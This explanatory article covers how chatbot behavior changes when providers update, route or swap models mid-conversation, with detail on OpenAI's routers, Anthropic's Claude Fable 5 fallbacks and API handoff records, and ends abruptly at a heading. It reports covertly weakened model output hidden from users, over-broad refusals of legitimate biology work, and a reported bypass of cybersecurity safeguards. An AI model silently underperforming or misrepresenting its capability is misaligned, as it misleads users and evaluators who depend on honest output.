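# Behavioral continuity when a deployed AI model is updated, routed or replaced mid-conversation

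## What would it mean for a chatbot to stay the same?

Behavioral continuity is the degree to which a chatbot's abilities, refusals, style and stated commitments stay the same after the model behind it changes. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a product that a company builds around a large language model, a program whose behavior comes mostly from billions of numbers, called weights, that the company sets during training. Companies retire models, send some messages to cheaper ones, revise a model without renaming it and adjust the software around it. Any of these changes can happen during a conversation, but users tend to assume the same model is still answering because they see one name and one continuous conversation.

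Whether such a change matters depends on what people want to stay the same. That is harder to define than it looks, mainly because a language model often gives different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed the model.

### How one model can continue another's conversation

A model keeps no memory between replies. Each time a user sends a message, the application (ChatGPT's website, say, or a bank's customer service tool) adds it to the conversation so far and sends the whole transcript to a model, which produces one reply.

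Developers see this when they use an API, the interface through which their software calls a provider's models. An example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* sends three messages in a single request: a greeting from the user, a one-word greeting labeled as the assistant's, and a question about language models. Only the question is new. Each message carries a role and some text, and nothing records which model wrote the assistant's line. Claude may not have written it, since Anthropic lets developers make up earlier assistant turns. OpenAI likewise describes each request to its models as independent and stateless.

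Both companies also offer to store the conversation for the developer. OpenAI lets a new request refer to an earlier response by its ID, and Anthropic is testing "message threads" that expire five minutes after their last request. The service, rather than the model, stores the text. The model still receives the earlier text as input, and OpenAI still bills the developer for all of it at every turn.

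In a handoff, one model stops and another continues the conversation. The application only has to change the model name in the request and send the same transcript. The new model receives the old model's answers labeled as its own would be, though perhaps without the hidden reasoning behind them. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that deployed systems routinely switch models partway through a conversation because of upgrades, routing between providers, and fallbacks, where a second model answers because the first is blocked, overloaded or unavailable.

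### Names, snapshots and serving systems

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. The format of a name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or identifies a single snapshot. On Anthropic's API, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". The name "claude-sonnet-4-6" has the same format but identifies a single snapshot, and Anthropic commits to never updating its weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a "common misconception" that the newer names can point to different snapshots over time.

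Other providers have different rules for when the model behind a name can change. Google has "stable" names, which it says "usually don't change", and "latest" aliases, which it moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Models* catalog lists "Chat Latest", which refers to whichever model from the company's Instant line ChatGPT currently uses. People who only use the app mostly see a product name and perhaps a menu, not these identifiers.

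A chatbot's behavior can change even when its model snapshot stays the same. The weights are only one part of the serving system, which is everything that turns a request into a reply. The other parts include the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's first message), settings such as how long the model reasons, the classifiers that check requests and replies and can block them, the router that decides which model answers, and the underlying software and hardware. Anthropic acknowledges that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while a model ID stays fixed. It describes the effects as occasional and minor, and tells developers who notice odd behavior from a previously stable model that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

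Changes in a product on top of the API can be less minor. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the weights:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits.
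- On March 26 it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour, so that the model carried on without a record of why it had done what it did.
- On April 16 it added a system-prompt instruction to write less, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop when that line was present.

Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code saw the same model name throughout the weeks when the problem occurred. Developers who called Opus 4.6 through the API were unaffected. Anthropic also had trouble detecting the problem because early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback, and its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce it.

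### Three kinds of change

A chatbot can change in three ways. A different model can take over during a conversation, a new version can replace the old one under the same name, or the provider can change the serving system without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the first half of 2026 include examples of all three.

When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro, depending on which variant the user had been talking to. A week after this permanent switch, OpenAI introduced a temporary one, making GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reach their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The smaller model does not appear in the menu, so these users are switched to it without choosing it.

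On May 28, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name in both ChatGPT and the API. The update was meant to make the model write more naturally and produce fewer overlong or bullet-heavy replies.

The serving system can change too. In January, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt. The same month, it shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the thinking time at the Extended setting, which people select when they want the model to think for longer, and restored it on February 4, more than three weeks later.

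These changes can all feel alike to the user, but they call for different precautions. Requesting a snapshot instead of an alias protects a developer from a new version under the same name, but not from a new classifier. Logging which model wrote each turn reveals a handoff, but a rewritten system prompt won't show up in that log. The changes can also combine. A person who reopens a month-old chat may get a new model, under new instructions, continuing from text that a different model wrote under the old ones.

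### What can stay the same

At least five things can persist or change: what the system can do, what it refuses, how it writes, which facts it asserts, and what it has promised. They need not change together. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for measuring models with methods from psychology, describes plausible cases in which a model becomes more cautious but less informative, hallucinates less (makes fewer confident false statements) but refuses more, or becomes warmer but also more sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user). There may then be no single answer to whether the model got worse. Even a clear improvement can break something. For example, the more readable style that GPT-5.5 Instant adopted on May 28 would have caused problems for any software written to extract bulleted items from its replies.

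Ability, refusals and style are easier to check than promises, since a tester can put the same fresh questions to the old system and the new one. A promise exists only inside a particular conversation. Suppose a coding assistant says early on that it will ask before deleting any file, and a different model takes over an hour later. The promise is now a line of text in the new model's input, which the new model may or may not follow. A test that starts from an empty conversation can't show whether it will.

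A tester can ask a factual question outside any conversation, but the model may answer differently when the transcript already contains an answer. Khraishi and colleagues had one model answer the first questions about a passage and another answer the later ones. The new model sometimes treated the earlier answers as settled and stayed consistent with them, and even with what they only implied, although it could still check the passage. High continuity is therefore not always good for the user, because the new model can carry forward an earlier mistake.

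### Randomness as the baseline

Even an unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt, which makes it harder to say what staying the same means. This variation is mostly by design. To write a reply, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Since each token affects the ones after it, an early difference between two replies can make the rest very different.

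In practice, some randomness remains even at temperature zero, which should remove it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He describes asking an open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

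The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so other people's traffic slightly changes the numbers used to compute a reply. This usually makes no difference, but occasionally it changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the computation was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

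Chance can also affect whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request, which matters more than whether it answers "Queens" or "New York City". In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at various temperatures and with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws). For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome varied between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Another model labeled the replies, and its labeling accounts for some of this variation, but when Larsen kept only the replies on which two such judges agreed, the outcome still varied for 17.5% of requests. Outcomes varied most for requests to reproduce copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. The models had 7 to 12 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots, so the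 percentages may not apply to those chatbots.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers disagreed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference between versions has to be larger than this kind of self-disagreement to show that a model has changed.

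*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) treats a single response as one draw from a random variable and describes a model by the whole distribution. This means sending the same prompt many times, sorting the replies into outcomes that matter, and counting how often each occurs. Two systems are continuous on that prompt if the frequencies are similar, even if no two replies match word for word.

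Take a model that refuses a certain request 10% of the time. The provider changes something, and now it refuses 30% of the time. A user who tried the request once before the change and once after would see one of four things:

| Before, then after | Chance if the rate stays at 10% | Chance if the rate rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Complies, complies | 81% | 63% |
| Complies, refuses | 9% | 27% |
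| Refuses, complies | 9% | 7% |
| Refuses, refuses | 1% | 3% |

Although the refusal rate has tripled, the user sees no difference about two times in three (63% plus 3%). Even a new refusal doesn't prove much. It is three times as likely if the rate has risen as if it hasn't, so a user who initially saw a 1-in-20 chance that the provider had changed the model in this way should now put it at about 1 in 7, which still leaves luck as the more likely explanation.

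Repeating the test helps distinguish a real change from chance. If a model's refusal rate rises from 10% to 30%, ten tries before and ten after are not really enough to show it, since an unchanged model would refuse three or more times in ten about 7% of the time. With a hundred tries before and after, the expected counts are 10 and 30 refusals, and chance typically moves each by only three to five, so the gap becomes hard to dismiss as luck. Statistical tests can check this formally.

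Testing whether a chatbot keeps a promise or stands by an earlier factual claim means sending the whole transcript many times to both the old and new systems and comparing how often each stays consistent with it. Counting results for each request also matters, because an overall rate can hide changes. A model with a 10% refusal rate might refuse any given request one time in ten, or it might always refuse the same tenth of requests. If an update swaps that tenth for a different one, the overall rate stays at 10%, but a nurse whose routine dosage question used to get an answer could now get a refusal every time.

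## Why do providers switch models within a conversation, and what have they told users?

A provider may switch models during a conversation because a question is hard, a cheaper model will do, the user has reached a limit, or something has broken. It may also switch because the topic is sensitive, it suspects misuse, or a government has restricted the model. The reason affects how much the provider wants to tell the user. A company loses little by announcing that a hard question went to a stronger model, but it may fear that announcing a safety measure will help people get around it. Anthropic acted on that fear in June 2026 and reversed its decision a day later.

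### Reasons for switching

A reasoning model writes out long hidden reasoning before it answers. This helps with hard questions but takes more time and computing power, so providers try to save it for the questions that need it. For example, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT's voice mode has since September 2026 been able to turn to one of two stronger models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, for searches and harder questions. Users choose the model with the same controls as in text chat.

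Providers also switch models when a user reaches a usage limit, as with the GPT-5.4 mini fallback, and the fallback model can itself change. For people who reached their limit on ChatGPT's Instant model, the fallback changed from GPT-5 Instant Mini to GPT-5.3 Instant Mini on April 9, 2026, and then to GPT-5.5 Instant Mini on July 6.

Faults can also change which model responds. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. The next day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the router had been down for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

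Providers switch models for safety both when a topic is sensitive and when they suspect misuse. OpenAI may move a ChatGPT conversation about an emotional crisis to a model it considers better suited to the topic, which may answer more carefully than the original model would have. Anthropic may move a Claude request that looks like an attempt to write malware to a less capable model, since a weaker model can do less damage. A programmer whose harmless request resembles malware may then get a weaker answer too.

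OpenAI usually gives notice before it removes a model from ChatGPT. In 2026 it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. Existing GPT-4.5 conversations could then continue on GPT-5.5. Legal orders are rarer and can leave no time to prepare. When the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models on June 12, 2026, the company shut them off for everyone the same day.

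### OpenAI's routers

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked models from a menu. The GPT-5 router chose for them at each message, based on the type of conversation, the question's complexity, whether the answer needed tools such as web search, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when people switched models manually. Altman reported within days that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Many people were getting a stronger model than they would have thought to ask for, but they couldn't be sure in advance which model would answer each message.

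In late September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded with a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. Turley wrote that OpenAI had begun testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch partway through to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. He said that routing happened message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if the user asked.

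Turley compared this to the way ChatGPT already sent harder questions to reasoning models. The mechanism is similar, but people who select GPT-4o by name have asked for a particular model, while people who leave the choice to a router have at least accepted that the model may vary. Turley also noted that OpenAI had mentioned the plan before, which told users that such switches could happen but not when one was happening. Telling users which model is active only when they ask is a weak form of disclosure, because it only helps people who already suspect a switch, and someone in the middle of an emotional conversation may not think to ask. With per-message routing, the answer can also be out of date one message later.

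In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning models. They now got the fast Instant model unless they asked for reasoning. This undid much of the router's effect, because the rise in reasoning use from under 1% to 7% had come from people who mostly didn't select it manually.

In February 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that an older model was answering requests they had sent to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was rerouting requests to GPT-5.2 when its automated checks flagged a possible cybersecurity risk.

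Automatic switching to reasoning lasted longer for paying users, as an optional setting. On March 17, 2026, OpenAI simplified ChatGPT's model menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved automatic switching into a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". The setting was initially on for anyone whose last chat had used the old Auto mode. After OpenAI renamed the reasoning levels on June 10, the setting controlled whether Instant could switch to Medium. On September 14, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide. Subscribers who want more reasoning now select it themselves. Free and Go users have had a Think button for the same purpose since August.

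About thirteen months after launching the GPT-5 router, OpenAI had dropped its main function for most individual users but kept the safety routing. In its September announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes" and mentioned no way to turn this off.

Changing the reasoning level by hand can also change the model. In the GPT-6 release of October 2026, the levels from Instant to Extra High use GPT-6 Sol for paying users, but Pro uses GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna. Someone who moves from Extra High to Pro mid-conversation therefore switches models, perhaps thinking they have only increased the same model's reasoning effort.

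Presets can change in a similar way. When OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, on October 26, it warned that some subscribers might see Terra at Medium reasoning effort among the default presets where they had previously seen GPT-6.1 Sol at Light. The menu names the model, so an attentive user can notice the change.

### Claude Fable 5's visible and hidden safeguards

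Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, describing it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available and risky enough to need new safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted organizations.

The launch post described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable 5. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and argued that an answer from Opus was far better for them than a refusal from Fable.

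There was a fourth area, which the launch post left out. It concerned the development of frontier LLMs, the most advanced language models, and covered work such as building the infrastructure to train them or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic disclosed it only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety. Willison (2026) quoted the original wording, which said that, unlike the others, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic would make Fable 5 itself less effective, using one of three kinds of method:

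- changing the prompt before the model received it;
- applying steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity while it writes;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training only a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Some press accounts blurred the distinction between switching models and limiting the same model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the hidden measure as a switch to a less capable model, which Anthropic's text rules out. A log of which model wrote each turn would not have revealed the measure, because it would have correctly listed Fable 5 throughout, even though Fable 5's capabilities were limited.

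One sentence in Anthropic's launch post is misleading. It said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But a session in which Anthropic had quietly weakened Fable 5 would also have counted as having no fallback. Anthropic estimated that such cases were rare, but they were the ones in which users most needed to know that the model's performance had changed.

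The backlash began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) collected objections from open-source researchers, policy experts and former Anthropic employees. Many objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behavior.

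Other critics accepted restrictions as long as users were told about them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, that Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, though they were frustrating. But Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user is misaligned by definition.

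On June 10, Anthropic announced that it would keep the restriction but no longer hide it. Flagged requests about frontier LLM development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology, and developers using the API would get a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On June 11, the company revised the system card and recorded the change in its changelog.

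In the revised version of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic attributes the restriction to concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The company also pointed out that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. A spokesperson told Fortune that national security was another reason, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their own chips. None of these reasons for refusing the work explains why Anthropic at first chose to hide the refusal.

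### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained why it had chosen invisible safeguards when it abandoned them. According to the statement, which Willison (2026) also reproduced, visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. Anthropic could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

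A visible block might require a broader classifier because someone trying to get past it can see when a wording has failed and keep trying others until one works. To withstand this, the classifier must catch many possible rewordings of each forbidden request, so it will also catch innocent requests that resemble them. If the reply merely gets somewhat worse, the person has no clear sign that a wording has failed. They may not realize that anything has blocked them, especially if they have never seen how well the model does the same work at full strength.

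When Anthropic made the safeguards visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. If the warning was right, the people who had demanded visibility would get some of those false positives, since they were the most likely to ask about training infrastructure.

Anthropic's other decisions weaken this argument. It considered cyberattacks and biological weapons dangerous enough to justify very broad classifiers, yet it made those classifiers visible from the first day. Lambert asked at the time why AI research couldn't have the same kind of classifier, and Anthropic switched to one almost immediately.

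The precision problem also seems to have been temporary. By September 2026, after three months of work on the visible classifier, Anthropic listed frontier LLM development among the areas where its false-positive rates were lowest. It has not published the rates, so one can't tell how the classifier compares with the hidden safeguard it replaced.

Anthropic also discourages probing by billing for requests that its biology, distillation or frontier-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Legitimate users are billed too when a classifier blocks their requests by mistake, but they know when this has happened.

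Researchers objected to hiding the safeguard on practical as well as moral grounds. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to speed up the software that trains a model, and the revised software is no faster. The engineer's idea may be bad, the task may be too hard for Fable 5, or Anthropic may have held Fable 5 back. If the safeguard is hidden, the engineer can't tell which. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% of traffic is little comfort, because nobody outside the company could know whether their own work was part of it.

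Evaluations have the same problem, and the visible fallbacks suggest how large it could be. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, described how independent testers handled them. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, the score was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave nearly the same score, 75.14% and 74.92%.

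Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, could also separate the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those where the safeguards had diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group and 17.6% for the second. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching.

They could do this only because they had a record of each switch. If someone had run a benchmark on designing AI chips or training infrastructure during Fable 5's first days, the hidden safeguards might have lowered the score by an unknown amount, without any sign of this in the results. Such benchmarks help outsiders judge how close AI systems are to speeding up AI research, the risk Anthropic cited as its reason for the safeguards. A falsely low score could have led people to underestimate that risk.

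Overall, the evidence favors the researchers. Hiding the safeguards mostly gained Anthropic an earlier release and fewer false positives in one small area, for a short time. It also meant that nobody doing AI research could fully trust the model's work, including the great majority whom the safeguards never affected. Lambert praised the quick reversal but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

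### False positives and the June suspension

Visible safeguards also had problems. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Goldman quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the model, saying it couldn't help with cancer research and became "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. Within days, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

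The 5% figure is compatible with the complaints because the fallbacks were very unevenly distributed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, recorded them on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Most people writing emails or ordinary software would never have seen a fallback, while a biologist might have seen one on almost every question. The 5% figure also counts sessions rather than messages, so it doesn't show how much of a conversation a switch affected.

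Anthropic later confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that the extreme fallback rate in biology was deliberate. It had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. By the time of the report, Anthropic had retrained its classifier on rewritten rules, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now handled most questions about lab results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks. Anthropic said the model was still not usable for professional biology research.

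On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic apologized for the disruption in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said it believed the order was a misunderstanding. Other Claude models remained available, but anyone in the middle of a project with Fable 5 had to switch models or wait.

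The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that, in its tests, Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

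The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the same name and a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who asked the same debugging question on June 11 and July 2 might have gotten Fable 5 the first time and Opus 4.8 the second. Anthropic disclosed the increase in false positives in its announcement and notified users when the classifier blocked a request.

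### What users see now

The fallback rules have become more complicated since the launch, partly because Anthropic has released more models. Anthropic describes the current rules in two help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The table shows what happens in Claude's apps when a classifier flags a request.

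| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier LLM development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

"Dual-use" here means the same knowledge could help a drug developer or someone making a weapon. Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, but they don't trigger a switch to another model. The fallback model runs its own safety checks, so it may also refuse the request.

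When a switch happens, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with the fallback model until the user switches back, whereas the ChatGPT safety routing that Turley described works message by message. Anthropic's approach means fewer handoffs, but a single flagged message can leave someone with a weaker model for the rest of a long conversation if they miss the notice or forget about it.

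Switching back to Fable 5 may not work for long. The classifiers check everything the model reads, and the flagged request is still part of the conversation, so it can trigger another fallback. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message, but that won't always help, because the cause may be something the user never typed, such as a file, an entry in Claude's memory, or a web page Claude found while answering an innocent question.

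Users can turn off automatic model switching in Claude's settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either reword the message or send it to a less capable model. They still don't get Fable 5's answer to the original request, but no other model replies without their agreement. On the API, Claude refuses flagged requests by default and switches models automatically only if the developer has set up a fallback.

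For a while, OpenAI let paying users turn off automatic switching for harder questions. It later removed that kind of switching for Plus and Pro altogether. Users can also turn off Fast answers, which answers common factual questions more quickly but without drawing on their past chats or memory. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that may pause or stop a conversation if an agent seems to have misinterpreted its instructions. The user then decides how to proceed. This interrupts the work but makes the intervention obvious, as happens with Claude when automatic switching is turned off.

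Notices of a model switch can be easy to miss in coding tools. Anthropic lists Claude Code among the products where fallbacks come with a notice and a label. But in June, *The Batch* reported that Claude Code recorded the switch as a separate event in its log, not in the text of the answer. Evaluators who had saved only the answers could not tell which model had written them, and had to search the logs for the tasks Opus 4.8 had worked on. A person watching the screen and a program collecting the output may need different kinds of disclosure.

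Microsoft's GitHub and Google have disclosed model switches differently in their coding tools. When GitHub introduced automatic model selection for its Copilot assistant in September 2025, users could hover over a reply to see which model had written it. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, displayed a message that year when it moved a session from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so users learned of the switch without having to check.

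## What does the new model receive at a handoff?

After a handoff, the new model gets everything the user and the old model wrote to each other. It often doesn't get the old model's hidden reasoning, and it may miss a tool call the old model had started. The provider also has to process the whole conversation again for the new model, which takes time and money. Anthropic has documented this more fully than OpenAI or Google.

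### Text, instructions and settings

The new model receives all the visible text of the conversation, including the old model's answers. OpenAI tells developers that its API treats any message labeled as the assistant's as written by the model itself. After a handoff, this is wrong for the messages the old model wrote.

The new model also receives tool results. A tool lets a model ask other software to do something, such as search the web or edit a file. The result becomes part of the transcript, so the results of a search in turn 1 are still there if a new model takes over at turn 5.

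The new model receives the system prompt only if the application sends it again, which is easy to forget when the provider stores the conversation. With Google's *Interactions API*, a request that refers to a stored conversation inherits the earlier inputs and outputs but not the system prompt, tools or settings. OpenAI's API reference page *Cancel a response* gives the same rule for instructions. If a developer writes separate code for the fallback model and leaves out the system prompt, users may blame the new model for behavior caused by the missing instructions.

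Some instructions may not reach the new model even when the developer is careful. An application can add a system message partway through a conversation, but not every Claude model accepts these. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* advises leaving such messages out when calling a model that doesn't accept them, and restoring them when the conversation returns to one that does. Suppose a shop's software adds a system message at turn 6 telling the assistant to stop quoting prices. If the conversation then moves to a model that doesn't accept such messages, that model won't know about the rule unless the developer passes it on in another form.

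Settings can change too. Developers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback can give the fallback model its own reply limit and reasoning settings. The API sometimes has to change a setting itself because the fallback model doesn't support it. For example, Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns off reasoning before the answer but keeps progress notes between tool calls. Its fallback, Sonnet 5, lacks it, so it runs with reasoning off entirely.

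### A handoff in the middle of an answer

Suppose a developer's code-review app requests Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The app streams replies, showing the text as the model writes it. In turns 1 and 2, Fable 5.1 finds a flaw in a login page and explains how to fix it. In turn 3, the user asks for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Fable 5.1 writes two paragraphs before a classifier stops it, and Opus 4.8 finishes the answer. In turn 4, the user asks for a test of the fix.

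The table shows what the app gets back at each turn, following the rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

| Turn | `model` at the start of the stream | `content` | `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5.1 | Fable's answer | No `fallback_message` entry |
| 2 | Fable 5.1 | Fable's answer | No `fallback_message` entry |
| 3 | Fable 5.1 | Fable's two paragraphs, a `fallback` block, then Opus's continuation | `message` for Fable 5.1, `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 |
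| 4 | Opus 4.8 | Opus's answer, with no `fallback` block | `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 only |

The `fallback` block in turn 3 marks where one model's output ends and the other's begins. It names both models and gives the reason for the switch, here a refusal in the category "cyber". The `usage.iterations` list is mainly a billing record. It has an entry for each model that tried to answer, because Anthropic charges each attempt at that model's own rates.

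The API adds Fable's two paragraphs to Opus 4.8's input as the start of the reply, and Opus continues from there. Anthropic normally doesn't let developers write the start of a reply for its recent models, but it makes an exception after a refusal. For developers who write their own retry code, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a token that comes with some refusals and lets another model continue the partial answer. The token expires after five minutes.

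In turn 4, the request goes straight to Opus 4.8 because of sticky routing. After a fallback, the API stores the name of the model that answered and a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the conversation so far. For about an hour, it sends further requests in that conversation to the same model without trying Fable first, since Fable's classifiers would probably block the flagged exchange again.

This can cause errors in software that tracks which model answered. No model refused in turn 4, so the content has no `fallback` block. A program that looks only for the block will attribute turn 4, and any later turns that Opus answers, to Fable. A program that reads only the model name at the start of the stream will get turn 4 right but attribute all of turn 3 to Fable. The `fallback_message` entry in the usage record appears for both turns, but it also appears when the last fallback model refuses,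 so the program also needs to check that the reply isn't a refusal.

Sticky routing isn't guaranteed. Anthropic warns developers that the API may try the requested model again at any time. Sticky routing also applies only to requests that include the fallback setting. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) point out in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. A user who clicks "retry" in turn 4 might then get a refusal from Fable instead of another answer from Opus.

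Some applications run several agents in one session, each with its own conversation. When a classifier blocks one agent, only that agent moves to the fallback model. Opus and Fable can then be working on different parts of the same project.

Anthropic's API creates these records only when a classifier causes the switch. If Fable is overloaded or the user has hit a rate limit, the API returns an error. Any switch then happens in the developer's own software or in a gateway, a service that passes requests to one or more providers, and the developer has to record the handoff separately.

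### Streaming and non-streaming replies

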